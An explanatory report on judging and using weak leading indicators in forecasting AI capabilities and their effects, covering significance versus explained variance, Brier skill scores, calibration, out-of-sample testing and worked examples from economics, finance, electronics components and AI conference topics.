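# How to assess and use weak leading indicators in forecasting AI capabilities and their effects

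## What makes an indicator reliable but weak

A leading indicator is a measurement that is available before an outcome and helps predict it. For example, builders need permits before they start work, so the number granted in spring helps predict construction jobs in autumn. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) look for similar measurements, such as scores on a programming test or counts of job advertisements, that might give early notice of what AI systems will be able to do and how they will affect society. Many of the indicators they find are weak. A weak indicator has a real link to the outcome that shows up again in new data, but it explains only a small share of the outcome's variation.

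Lead time is the time between the signal and the outcome. Publication delays shorten it, so a March figure published in July gives four months less warning. Other measurements move with an outcome instead of ahead of it. Electricity use rises and falls with factory output in the same month, which helps in estimating output before the official figure arrives but helps much less in forecasting next year's output. Such measurements are easy to mistake for leading indicators when the outcome changes slowly. If employment next year will resemble employment this year, anything that moves with employment now will also correlate with employment next year. A leading indicator is useful only if it improves a forecast that already uses the outcome's present value. It doesn't have to cause the outcome, just as a falling barometer precedes a storm without causing it.

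### Significance and explained variance

Evidence that an indicator works is usually a statement that its link to the outcome is statistically significant, which by convention means that the p-value is below 0.05. Wasserstein and Lazar's *The ASA Statement on p values*, written for the American Statistical Association, informally defines the p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a data summary at least as extreme as the one observed. The model typically assumes that the indicator and the outcome are unrelated.

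Explained variance, or R², is the share of the variation in an outcome that a predictor accounts for, from 0 to 1. With one indicator and a straight-line relationship it is the square of the correlation coefficient r. Significance depends on r and also on the number of independent cases n, through the statistic

t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²),

which has to exceed roughly 2 in large samples. A correlation of 0.02 in 10,000 independent cases gives t = 2.0 and a p-value just under 0.05. It is significant, and it explains 0.02² = 0.0004 of the variance, or 0.04%. The smallest correlation that passes the test shrinks as cases accumulate:

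| Independent cases | Smallest significant correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 40% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.04% |

This arithmetic is why Wasserstein and Lazar warn that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough, and that a large effect can produce an unimpressive one if the sample is small. The arithmetic also assumes that the observations are independent. A hundred monthly readings from each of a hundred occupations make 10,000 rows, but if the readings within an occupation barely change, the effective sample is closer to a hundred.

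The size of the errors matters most to a forecaster. An R² of 0.04 shrinks the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) by 2%, and an R² of 0.0004 shrinks it by 0.02%, too little to notice. *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors* (2015) describes how geneticists searched whole genomes for variants associated with disease and found many significant ones, which then proved of little use for predicting who would fall ill. The paper also demonstrates that variables can predict well without appearing highly significant, so a search that keeps only the most significant candidates can discard useful ones.

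Even people with professional training can mistake a precise estimate of a small effect for evidence of a large one. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports three randomized experiments whose participants included medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants who saw charts showing only how precisely the average was estimated could significantly overestimate the treatment effects. Those whose charts also showed the spread of individual outcomes judged the effects more accurately.

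### Scoring a forecast against a simple one

A forecast can be right most of the time and contain almost no information. *Forecast verification*, a guide by weather scientists in the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research (JWGFVR), includes a made-up year of rain forecasts in which the forecaster is right on 304 of 365 days, or 83%. It rained on only 105 days that year, so someone who forecast "dry" every day would have been right 71% of the time. The forecaster deserves credit only for the difference of 12 percentage points.

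A signal must improve on a simple forecast, called the reference forecast. JWGFVR lists random chance, persistence (no change from the latest observation) and climatology (the long-run average) as reference forecasts. Outside meteorology, the counterpart of climatology is the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs regardless of what the signal shows. For a quantity that has been rising for years, a continued trend is a fairer reference, because any other rising quantity will correlate with it and may add nothing to a forecast that already includes the trend.

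For forecasts in the form of probabilities, the usual measure of error is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened, coded 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The skill score then expresses the improvement as a fraction:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the reference forecast).

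A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast no better than the reference has 0, and a worse one is negative.

Suppose a forecaster follows ten software firms to see which will cut staff within a year, and five do. Some time earlier five of the ten had frozen hiring. Three of the firms with a freeze went on to cut staff, as did two of the firms without one. The reference forecast is the base rate of 50% for every firm, with a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who uses the freezes gives 60% to firms that had one and 40% to the rest:

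| Hiring freeze | Cut staff | Firms | Forecast | Squared error per firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 3 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| yes | no | 2 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| no | yes | 2 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| no | no | 3 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The errors add up to 2.40, so the Brier score is 0.24 and the skill score is 1 − 0.24/0.25 = 0.04. The correlation between freezes and cuts in this table is 0.2, and its square is also 0.04. The match is exact because the reference is the base rate and each group's forecast equals its own observed frequency; under those conditions skill and explained variance are the same number. (The forecaster here took the 60% and 40% from the same ten firms that supplied the score, which flatters any indicator.)

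If a forecaster treats the same freezes as strong evidence and forecasts 90% and 10%, the Brier score rises to 0.33 and the skill score falls to −0.32. Even forecasts of 70% and 30% score no better than ignoring the signal. A weak indicator supports small movements away from the base rate, and a forecaster who makes large ones would do better without it.

### Calibration without skill

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 60% happen 60% of the time, and likewise for every other probability used. (Meteorologists call this reliability, but in this report "reliable" describes an indicator whose link to the outcome holds up.) The forecaster who said 60% and 40% was perfectly calibrated and had a skill of 4%. The reference forecast was also perfectly calibrated but had a skill of zero. More generally, *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023)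 notes that always forecasting the base rate gives perfect calibration but no discrimination, which is the ability to tell cases apart.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give the starkest version. Rain falls on odd days and never on even days. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated over the long run, yet their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. The difference comes out when the score is split into two parts,

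Brier score = refinement + calibration error.

Refinement is the variance of outcomes within each group of occasions that received the same forecast, averaged over all occasions. Calibration error is the average squared distance between each group's forecast and the frequency observed in it. For the ten software firms, refinement is 0.24 however the forecaster labels the two groups. Labeling them 60% and 40% adds no calibration error, while labeling them 90% and 10% adds 0.09.

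Miscalibration is fairly easy to correct. Each forecast can be replaced with how often the event happened on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number. Foster and Hart prove that, in the long run, this removes the part of the score due to miscalibration. It can't fix poor sorting, because sorting cases better takes new knowledge about which ones differ. In their rain example, a third forecaster says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. That forecaster is miscalibrated but scores 0.0625, far better than the calibrated forecast of 50%.

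A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence that an indicator is useful. If the base rate is 50% and the indicator's correlation with the outcome is 0.02, forecasts that accurately reflect the indicator would stay between about 49% and 51%. They could remain well calibrated indefinitely and still hardly ever change a decision.

### Where the weakness comes from

An indicator can explain little of the variance in an outcome because the outcome is mostly chance, because the indicator poorly measures the thing that matters, or because it captures only one of many causes. A large study of American children contains examples of all three. Hundreds of researchers competed to predict school grades at age 15 from 12,942 survey variables gathered between birth and age 9, using data on 2,121 children to build their models. The best R² on children held back from the training data was 0.19,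 which means the typical error was about a tenth smaller than if every child had been predicted to get the average grade. To find out why the predictions weren't better, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, oversampling those with children whose grades the best algorithm had predicted badly.

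One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. That term he had been attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered. Data collected by age 9 could not have included these events, so for anyone forecasting at that date they were chance. Forecasters can reduce the role of chance by changing the question. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, observe that a person's vote is easier to predict at the next election than three elections from now, and that chance plays a different-sized role in whether someone will have a child than in when they will have one. Forecasting a total instead of a single case also helps. In baseball, batting skill explains about 0.3% of the variation in the result of one turn at bat, but over a season of several hundred turns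 much of the luck averages out.

If an indicator is weak because it is poorly measured, the remedy is different, and the forecaster should improve the measurement before looking for new indicators. Hennessey, whose grade average was 1.25 against a prediction of 2.71, had answered "not very close" to a survey question about her mother. That was the bottom of a four-point scale, so her violent home got the same score as many milder cases. Random error weakens an indicator's apparent link to the outcome by a predictable amount. If half the variation in the readings is error, an indicator that would otherwise explain 10% of the variance in the outcome appears to explain only 5%. Averaging four independent readings would bring that back up to 8%.

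When an indicator captures only one of many causes, the forecaster also needs data on the others. Lola did better than predicted, 3.75 against 3.04, perhaps because a neighbour got her ready for school and her grandparents took the family in, but the survey recorded neither. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), the working paper behind the 2024 article, separates irreducible error, the spread of outcomes among people who look identical in the data, from learning error, the mistakes made in estimating the average for such people. Adding predictors reduces irreducible error but may increase learning error, which is the only one of the two that more cases reduce. Learning error may grow because there is more to estimate. A model with 1,000 predictors and all their pairwise interactions has 500,500 parameters.

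It is often hard to know which explanation applies. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) proposes comparing how much a model reduces error with the largest reduction possible from the same inputs. If an indicator explains 4% of the variance and the best possible rule using it would explain 5%, better modelling can add little and the forecaster needs different information. This comparison covers only the inputs already available. Yan and Rahal object to calling any outcome unpredictable, because predictability always depends on the information available. They point to newer work with administrative records and children's essays that is beginning to reach high accuracy. Lundberg and colleagues are more pessimistic, having found no small set of missing predictors that would have helped much, but they agree that irreducible error falls when the task changes. A forecaster can at least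 try measuring the indicator better and see whether explained variance rises.

### Why AI forecasting meets weak indicators so often

Outcomes such as employment depend on adoption, regulation and the business cycle as well as capability. A system that can do a job doesn't affect employment until firms buy it and reorganise work around it. Suppose capability is one of four independent causes of equal weight that together account for half the variation in an outcome, and chance accounts for the rest. A perfect measure of capability would then explain 12.5% of the variation. If half the variation in the actual measure is error, it would explain about 6%. None of these assumptions is extreme, yet together they make the measure a weak indicator.

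The measures also change. Once most systems score near the top of a test, the remaining differences are largely noise, and researchers move to a harder test that has only a few results at first. A link estimated on the old test may not hold for the new one.

Comparable past events are also scarce. An indicator that explains 6% of the variance needs about 120 independent cases to have a four-in-five chance of reaching statistical significance, and there have not been that many major AI milestones. With ten precedents, a test will usually miss a true link of that size, and any link that does reach significance will look far stronger than it is. Researchers instead study things that are plentiful, such as workers, job advertisements or test questions, and in such large samples even very small correlations easily reach significance.

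## How to test whether a signal improves a forecast

To test a signal, a forecaster makes two forecasts for each of many cases, one that ignores the signal and one that uses it, and compares their errors once the outcomes are known. Most mistakes in these tests come from using information that nobody had when the forecast was due.

### The steps in order

The forecaster starts by fixing the outcome and the horizon. Suppose someone suspects that the best AI score on a programming test tends to rise soon after many teams download the test. They could predict that the best published score will be at least ten points higher in six months, which could turn out false, whereas "scores will go up" is too vague to fail. Fixing the horizon matters as much as fixing the outcome, because someone who tries every horizon from one month to twelve and reports the best one has run twelve tests.

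The next step is to make a reference forecast. For a test score, this forecast should use the score's own history, such as its recent trend and the time since its last jump. A second forecast should add only the signal, so that any difference in error comes from the signal.

Each forecast may use only the data available on its date, including data on past outcomes as well as the signal. With a six-month horizon, a forecast dated 1 July can use a case that began on 1 January, but not one that began on 1 April, because that case has no outcome until October.

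Then, before looking at the test cases, the forecaster fixes the rule by writing down the formula, the expected direction, any cut-offs and how to treat missing values. Testing on held-back old data is weaker than testing on new cases, since researchers can keep adjusting a model until it does well on the held-back data too. Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, call this second-order over-fitting, and they trust a test most when researchers did not have the test data while building the model. If waiting for new cases would take too long, the forecaster can test the rule on past years in order, fitting it on everything before 2015, forecasting 2015, then adding 2015 to the data and forecasting 2016.

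Finally, the forecaster scores every case, including those where the signal appeared and nothing followed. Comparing the forecast errors with and without the signal in each case helps, because one or two lucky forecasts can produce a good average.

### A significant model meets new cases

Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, complained that large statistical studies of conflict had produced many statistically significant results but little accurate guidance about when conflicts would begin. The 2013 paper gives an example, using a much-cited model of civil war by the political scientists Fearon and Laitin to forecast the ten years after the model's data ended in 1999. Thirty-three civil wars began in those years. An alarm threshold of 50% probability would have caught two of them, with no false alarms. A threshold of 5% would have caught 21, with 508 false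 alarms.

The model's Brier score of 0.029 looks excellent only because wars are rare. Wars began in about 2.5% of the country-years, so a forecast of 2.5% for every country every year would have scored about 0.0245. Relative to that base-rate forecast, the model's skill was roughly −0.2.

This slightly understates how well the model did. Ward and colleagues let each country's probability accumulate until a war began, so Nigeria's rose from 15% in 2000 to 54% in 2004, and then scored the accumulated figure against that single year. Over the decade the probabilities added up to 81 wars. In 2000, before any had accumulated, they added up to 2, and 3 wars began. A fairer measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without it. It depends only on the order of the probabilities,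 not their size. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The model scored 0.651, so it sorted countries somewhat better than chance but not nearly well enough to serve as a warning system.

Choosing variables by a criterion other than statistical significance can improve predictions. *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors* reports that a method built for prediction cut the classification error on a breast cancer dataset from 30% to 8%. Researchers had already studied that dataset for a long time, so data from new patients would be a harder test.

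### What it costs to fit a signal

A real signal can make forecasts worse, because the forecaster has to estimate how strongly to respond to it, and that estimate will be slightly wrong.

Suppose an outcome has variance V, and a signal x, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, truly explains a share R² of it. The ideal forecast is the outcome's average plus βx, where β² = R²V. Whatever the signal can't explain is noise, with variance (1 − R²)V. If the forecaster estimates β from n independent cases, the variance of the estimate is approximately the noise divided by n:

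variance of the slope error ≈ (1 − R²)V / n.

In a new case the slope error gets multiplied by x. Since x has a variance of 1, the expected squared error of the forecast grows by the same amount, (1 − R²)V/n. Using the signal therefore removes R²V of error and adds (1 − R²)V/n. Dividing by V gives

expected gain in explained variance ≈ R² − (1 − R²)/n,

which is positive only if n is greater than (1 − R²)/R². A signal that truly explains 7% of the variance needs about 0.93/0.07 = 13 independent cases before it helps. A signal that explains 1% needs about 99. (The formula leaves out the error in estimating the average, which affects both forecasts.)

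| True R² | Cases to break even | Cases to keep half the signal's value | Cases for a four-in-five chance of significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 13 | 27 | 110 |
| 4% | 24 | 48 | 190 |
| 1% | 99 | 198 | 780 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 398 | 1,570 |

There is a wide range between the break-even point and the last column where a signal is worth using but its effect is hard to prove. With 300 cases, for example, a signal that explains 1% improves forecasts on average, but a significance test will fail to detect it more than half the time.

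The formula also gives a useless signal an expected score of −1/n, slightly below zero. Campbell and Thompson (2008) note this in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, crediting Clark and West, and add that a score of exactly zero on new cases is therefore weak evidence that the signal is real. But a zero score is no reason to use the signal, since a forecaster who ignored it would have done equally well.

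Forecasters can reduce the error that comes from estimating a slope by adjusting their forecasts less than the fitted slope suggests. At the break-even point, using the full slope gains nothing on average, but using half of it keeps half the improvement that the true slope would give. The estimation error grows in proportion to the number of signals fitted at once. Twenty slopes fitted on 200 cases add error equal to almost 10% of the variance, so twenty weak signals together can do far more harm than any one of them alone.

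### Searching through many candidates

With a significance threshold of 0.05, a useless signal passes one time in twenty. *P values and the search for significance* gives the example of a study that measures ten physiological variables in 100 people, where none of the variables predicts blood pressure. The chance that at least one appears significant is 40%. Among 100 useless signals that are unrelated to each other, about five will pass, and the chance that none does is 0.6%.

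Searching through many candidates also tends to make real signals look stronger than they are, because luck helps decide which ones pass. *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* warns that this inflation is worst in small data sets. A forecaster who uses the fitted slope of a selected signal without adjustment will respond too strongly to it.

One remedy is to divide the significance threshold by the number of candidates, which gives 0.0005 for 100 candidates. With 100 cases, however, this raises the smallest significant R² from 4% to about 12%, which hardly any weak signal will reach. It is better to keep the original threshold and retest the signals that pass, using new cases. Suppose ten of the 100 candidates each truly explain 4% of the variance and the other ninety explain nothing. A first test on 100 cases will keep about five of the real signals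 and four or five useless ones. A second test on 100 new cases, which also requires each signal to point in the same direction as before, will keep two or three of the real signals and usually none of the useless ones.

Novy-Marx (2015), in *Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals*, describes a search that many investors run without thinking of it as a search. They choose the direction of each signal so that it would have made money in the past, and then combine the signals. Ten unrelated, useless signals have t-statistics that average about 0.8 in size. If an investor sets each signal to its profitable direction and averages them, the combination has a t-statistic of about 2.5, which looks highly significant. The same thing can happen to anyone who builds an index of AI progress and decides after seeing the data whether each component counts for or against.

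### Cases that are not independent

The n in the break-even formula counts independent cases. If the rows of a data set fall into equal groups, a useful approximation is

effective cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρₓρₑ),

where m is the number of rows in each group, ρₓ is the correlation between the signal's values in two rows of the same group, and ρₑ is the same correlation for the forecast errors. Exposure scores, which rate how far an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do, often stay fixed for each occupation, so ρₓ is 1. In the earlier example of 100 occupations with 100 monthly readings each, a ρₑ of 0.5 would make the 10,000 rows worth about 198 independent cases. A score that explained 0.5% of the variance in employment growth would need 199 just to break even.

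Grouping also affects how to hold data back for testing. If the forecaster sets aside rows at random, the same occupation will appear in both the training and test data, and the rule can do well by learning which occupations were growing. Setting aside whole occupations prevents this. Setting aside whole periods deals with dependence between occupations, which arises when, for example, a recession hits all of them in the same month.

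Long horizons make observations dependent even in a single series. Thirty years of monthly data contain 349 twelve-month windows, but each shares eleven months with the next, and at most 30 of them don't overlap. To deal with this, Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, simulated 10,000 histories in which the signal moved as slowly as the real one but had no power to predict. They checked how often these histories produced a score as good as the actual one. This approach needs no special theory and works for most signals that change slowly.

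### Data as they stood at the time

Statistical agencies revise their figures for months or years. Robertson and Tallman point out that a forecaster can use only the figures available on the day of the forecast, so a test on revised data doesn't reproduce a realistic forecast.

The best-known dispute over this concerns the American index of leading economic indicators, which combines monthly series such as building permits, the length of the working week and stock prices. Earlier studies had found that the index predicted economic activity. In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) repeated the exercise with the provisional figures forecasters had at the time, and the index performed substantially worse. Only the revised index predicted industrial production. They suspected that the index's compilers had chosen its components for how well they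 fitted past data.

McGuckin and Ozyildirim defended the index in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index* (2003). Both worked for The Conference Board, which publishes it. They found little sign that the compilers had fitted the index to history and attributed most changes to the quality and availability of data. However, they acknowledged that the components introduced in 1996 removed two false recession signals from the index's past record. They also changed the test to forecast growth over short periods in a broader measure of current activity. Forecasts that used the index were then more accurate than those based only on that measure's past values, even with the components as they stood at each date.

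Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) found that the index does help to forecast industrial production in real time, which reverses the 1991 result. For the broader measure, a forecast based on that measure's own past was about as good. *Real-time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* finds the gain for industrial production at horizons of one to six months between 1989 and 2009. The gain is no longer significant if a researcher uses the index as first published but final figures for past industrial production, probably because the reference forecast then benefits from corrections nobody had yet made. Both forecasts have to use the data as it stood on the forecast date.

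So the same index passed or failed depending on the outcome, the period and the version of the data. People forecasting AI face a similar problem when a benchmark's maintainers correct faulty questions or rescore old systems. They can save a dated copy of each figure with little effort, but may not be able to reconstruct it later.

### The dispute over stock returns

Financial economists have argued for decades over signals that explain a percent or less of the variation in the equity premium, which is the return on shares above the interest on safe short-term government debt. The reference forecast is the average premium up to that date. Goyal and Welch (2004), in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, concluded that none of the usual variables would have helped a real investor improve on that average. In the published version, Welch and Goyal added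 that most of the models had predicted poorly for thirty years, and that many owed their earlier statistical significance to the years up to and including the oil shock of 1973–75.

Campbell and Thompson replied with the same kind of test and two restrictions. If the fitted slope has the opposite sign from the one theory predicts, the investor uses the historical average instead. If the forecast premium is negative, the investor replaces it with zero. In the early 1930s, for example, shares were very cheap relative to earnings, which ought to mean high returns ahead, but the slope fitted to earlier data was negative and produced a bad forecast. Some of their results for monthly returns, as explained variance:

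| Signal | Whole sample | New data, unrestricted | New data, both restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption relative to wealth | 2.60% | −1.36% | 0.27% |
| Ten-year average earnings relative to price | 1.36% | 0.33% | 0.43% |
| Dividends relative to price | 1.13% | −0.65% | 0.08% |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.86% | 0.52% | 0.55% |
| Gap between corporate and Treasury bond yields | 0.10% | −0.19% | −0.19% |

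Of the twelve signals Campbell and Thompson tested, five forecast better than the historical average without restrictions, and eight did with both restrictions. The signal that fitted past data best did worst on new data. It had three slopes to estimate from as little as twenty years of data. By the break-even formula, a signal with three slopes must explain about 1.2% of the variance to be worth using with 240 monthly cases. Even a signal with one slope must explain 0.4%, which is about as much as the better signals do explain. Like halving a slope, the restrictions reduce estimation error, in their case by ruling out some of the worst estimates. The restricted results look slightly too good, because Campbell and Thompson took the expected signs partly from the full sample, which an investor in 1935 didn't have.

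Gains this small can still be useful. Campbell and Thompson compare explained variance with the square of the Sharpe ratio, which is the average excess return divided by its standard deviation. The squared ratio is about 1.2% for monthly American stock returns, so a signal that explains 0.43% of their variance could raise an investor's average excess return by roughly 36% (0.43/1.2). Part of the increase comes from taking more risk, and the figure excludes trading costs.

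The two sides also disagree about what a failure means. Campbell and Thompson show in their working paper, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, that a signal with a real and constant link to returns is quite likely to do badly on new data for an extended period. Welch and Goyal accept that tests on new data have less power than tests on the whole sample, but they use them to check whether the link is stable. They also observe that the models failed late in the sample, not early. This is a strong point, because if error in estimating slopes were the whole explanation, forecasts should have been worst at the start, when there was least data.

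Campbell and Thompson's own figures support the suspicion that some links changed. In forecasts of annual returns without restrictions, the dividend-price ratio explained about 10% of the variance in 1927–56, 9% in 1956–80 and −16% in 1980–2005. They partly blame the growing use of share buybacks, which pay shareholders without counting as dividends. The ratio still measured dividends accurately, but dividends had become a poorer guide to what companies paid out.

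Newer signals have not lasted well either. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, examined 29 variables from 26 papers published after the earlier review, using data to the end of 2021. More than a third were no longer statistically significant even in the whole sample, and half of the rest performed poorly on new data. The whole sample included the years in which each signal was discovered, so where significance was lost, the later years must have been weak enough to cancel the favorable early results. Either luck in the original search or investors trading on a signal until it stopped working would produce this pattern. A forecaster can guard against both by giving more weight to a signal's record since publication.

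### Twenty indicators of technical advance

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) tests whether outside signals can predict jumps in technical capability, using 1,739,040 product records from the catalogs of two distributors of electronic components. It tracks 204 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips or the switching frequency of voltage regulators. It defines each capability's frontier as the best level so far of the top 1% of products released in a year, and counts an advance whenever the frontier improves by more than about 26% from one usable year to the next.

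Advances came in bursts. Among 29 capabilities studied in detail, 49 of 63 episodes of advance lasted a single year, which makes the exact year of an advance hard to forecast.

For each year from 2005 to 2023, M'Hamdi and Jeong fitted two models on earlier years only and used them to forecast which capabilities would advance. The reference model used four facts about a capability's own history: how far the frontier had recently moved, how far the yearly top level had moved, how long ago the last advance was, and how high the frontier stood. The second model added twenty indicators from the surrounding market, including the number of manufacturers near the top, the growth in products on sale, advances in related capabilities, the movement of typical products, and the progress of the leading firm's nearest challenger. The test covered 2,393 forecasts by each model and 262 advances.

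The added indicators made the forecasts worse. The AUC fell by an average of 0.042 (95% interval 0.015 to 0.074), and it fell in 15 of the 19 years. Three runs of a more flexible type of model gave declines of between 0.039 and 0.046. The Brier score worsened from 0.0980 to 0.1048. Much of the loss of accuracy came from overconfidence. In the 40 cases where the larger model gave a probability between 30% and 40%, an advance followed only 10% of the time.

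In 2009, only four of the 80 cases were advances, and the AUC dropped from 0.539 to 0.283. In 2016, 32% of the values for the added indicators were missing, compared with 11% in the data used to fit the model. Leaving out these two unusual years shrinks the average loss to 0.024, but the interval still excludes zero.

The twenty indicators failed to improve on a reference model that was itself weak. Advances occurred in 10.9% of the cases, so a constant forecast of 10.9% would have had a Brier score of 0.0975, slightly better than the reference model, which used each capability's history. Nobody could have known that exact average in advance, but the comparison suggests that the history helped very little in estimating the probabilities.

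The test was unlikely to detect a small gain. The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 0.015, so a true AUC improvement of 0.042 would have had an 80% chance of reaching significance, and an improvement of 0.01 only about a 10% chance. These figures are optimistic, because the same capabilities recur from year to year and M'Hamdi and Jeong caution that the yearly results are not independent. A result near zero would therefore have been little evidence about weak indicators.

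The actual result was well below zero, which is good evidence against the twenty-indicator model as they fitted it but much weaker evidence against the individual indicators. The earliest fits used as few as 55 rows, and by the break-even formula, estimating twenty unrestricted slopes from so few rows would add error equal to about a third of the variance. The formula applies only loosely to these models, which penalized large slopes to limit that error, but such a test could easily miss a signal that explains 1% of the variance. M'Hamdi and Jeong also conclude only that these indicators in this form added no useful prediction.

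The researchers selected capabilities partly because they had changed enough over the whole period, which nobody could have known in 2005. Both models had this advantage, so the comparison is still fair, but advances may be more frequent in the data than a forecaster would see in practice. The researchers also had no information on prices, sales or the cost to customers of switching. They propose adding these next, and forecasting advances within a fixed horizon as well as in an exact year. Adding one indicator at a time, choosing its direction beforehand and limiting the size of its slope would also help to find a weak signal.

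## How to express the strength of a weak signal

The same signal can look impressive or negligible depending on which measure of its strength you report. One published test illustrates this well because its results fit in a table of four counts, from which you can calculate all the common measures.

### A warning sign for research topics

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) looked for signs in the publication record that a research topic was about to grow rapidly. It used software to extract topic labels from 80,814 papers accepted by five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Some topics grew steadily, while others jumped. Papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, rose from about 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025. Papers with a keyword containing "language model" numbered fewer than 340 a year through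 2022, then rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025.

Their warning sign has four parts. A topic gets a flag if it

- first reached three papers a year within the past three years,
- grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years,
- appeared at three or more of the five conferences, and
- had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

Khanbayov and Kurban fixed these thresholds using data from 2017–2021 and applied them to the 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022. They counted a topic as having "exploded" if it had at least three times as many papers in any year from 2023 to 2025 as in 2022.

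| | Tripled | Did not triple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

The rows give the probabilities a forecaster needs. Of the flagged topics, 26.8% tripled, compared with 7.2% of the others and 13.5% of all topics. The columns give the flag's hit rate and false-alarm rate. It preceded 19 of the 30 explosions (63%) and appeared in 52 of the 193 topics that didn't triple (27%). The false-alarm rate is close to the 26.8% above only by coincidence, but people often confuse the two measures. The false-alarm rate is a share of the topics that didn't triple, not of the 71 flags, of which 52 (73%) were false.

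| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30/223 | 13.5% |
| Probability if flagged | 19/71 | 26.8% |
| Probability if not flagged | 11/152 | 7.2% |
| Hit rate | 19/30 | 63% |
| False-alarm rate | 52/193 | 27% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 0.633/0.269 | 2.35 |
| Likelihood ratio of no flag | 0.367/0.731 | 0.50 |
| Odds ratio | (19 × 141)/(52 × 11) | 4.7 |
| Correlation | (19 × 141 − 52 × 11)/√(71 × 152 × 30 × 193) | 0.27 |
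| Explained variance | 0.267² | 7.1% |
| Brier skill score | 1 − 0.1082/0.1164 | 7.1% |
| p-value, if topics were independent | t = 4.1 | below 0.001 |

Explained variance and skill agree for the same reason as in the example of the ten software firms.

The p-value and the odds ratio are the entries that make the signal look strongest. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the odds of tripling were 19 to 52 for flagged topics and 11 to 141 for the rest. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, which is 4.7. Flagged topics were only 3.7 times as likely to triple (26.8% compared with 7.2%), but a reader could easily mistake the odds ratio for that figure. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the probabilities only when the outcome is rare in both groups.

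An indicator can have a very large odds ratio and still sort cases poorly. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* gives the example of a yes-or-no genetic marker that is present in 80% of people with a disease. With an odds ratio of 10, the marker would also be present in 29% of healthy people, and with an odds ratio of 1.5, it would be present in 73% of them. At 4.7, the odds ratio for the topic flag, the share would be 46%.

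The table omits accuracy, the measure on which the flag does worst. If a forecaster predicted that every flagged topic would triple and that no other topic would, 160 of the 223 predictions would be right, or 72%. Someone who predicted that no topic would triple would be right 87% of the time. No flagged topic had a better than even chance of tripling, so a forecaster who must answer yes or no should ignore the flag, though it may still help someone deciding which topics to follow. A weak signal usually changes probabilities without changing the most likely outcome, and a score based on yes-or-no answers doesn't measure that change.

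### Likelihood ratios and other base rates

A likelihood ratio is how many times more often a signal appears before the outcome than in cases without it. For a flag it is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The absence of a flag has its own ratio, the share of explosions that had no flag divided by the share of other topics that had none. To use either, a forecaster multiplies odds:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio.

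Before the flag, the odds of tripling were 30 to 193, or 0.155. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 2.35 gives odds of 0.365, or a probability of 26.8% (0.365 / 1.365). Without a flag, the odds fall to 0.078, or a probability of 7.2%. A likelihood ratio of 1 would not change the forecast.

Doctors use the same calculation to interpret tests. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, notes that the ratio does not depend on how common the disease is, whereas the probability of disease after a positive result does. For example, in *BIMS-GA*, a study of a panel of biomarkers for pancreatic cancer, the likelihood ratio for a positive result is 7.7. In the study sample, which contained many tumors by design, 90% of positive results were correct. If 5% of the people tested had the disease, only 29% of positive results would be correct.

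The same thing happens with explained variance. Here is the topic flag with its hit rate and false-alarm rate held fixed and only the base rate changed:

| Base rate | Probability if flagged | Probability if not flagged | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 11% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 13.5% | 27% | 7.2% | 7.1% |
| 30% | 50% | 18% | 12% |
| 50% | 70% | 33% | 13% |

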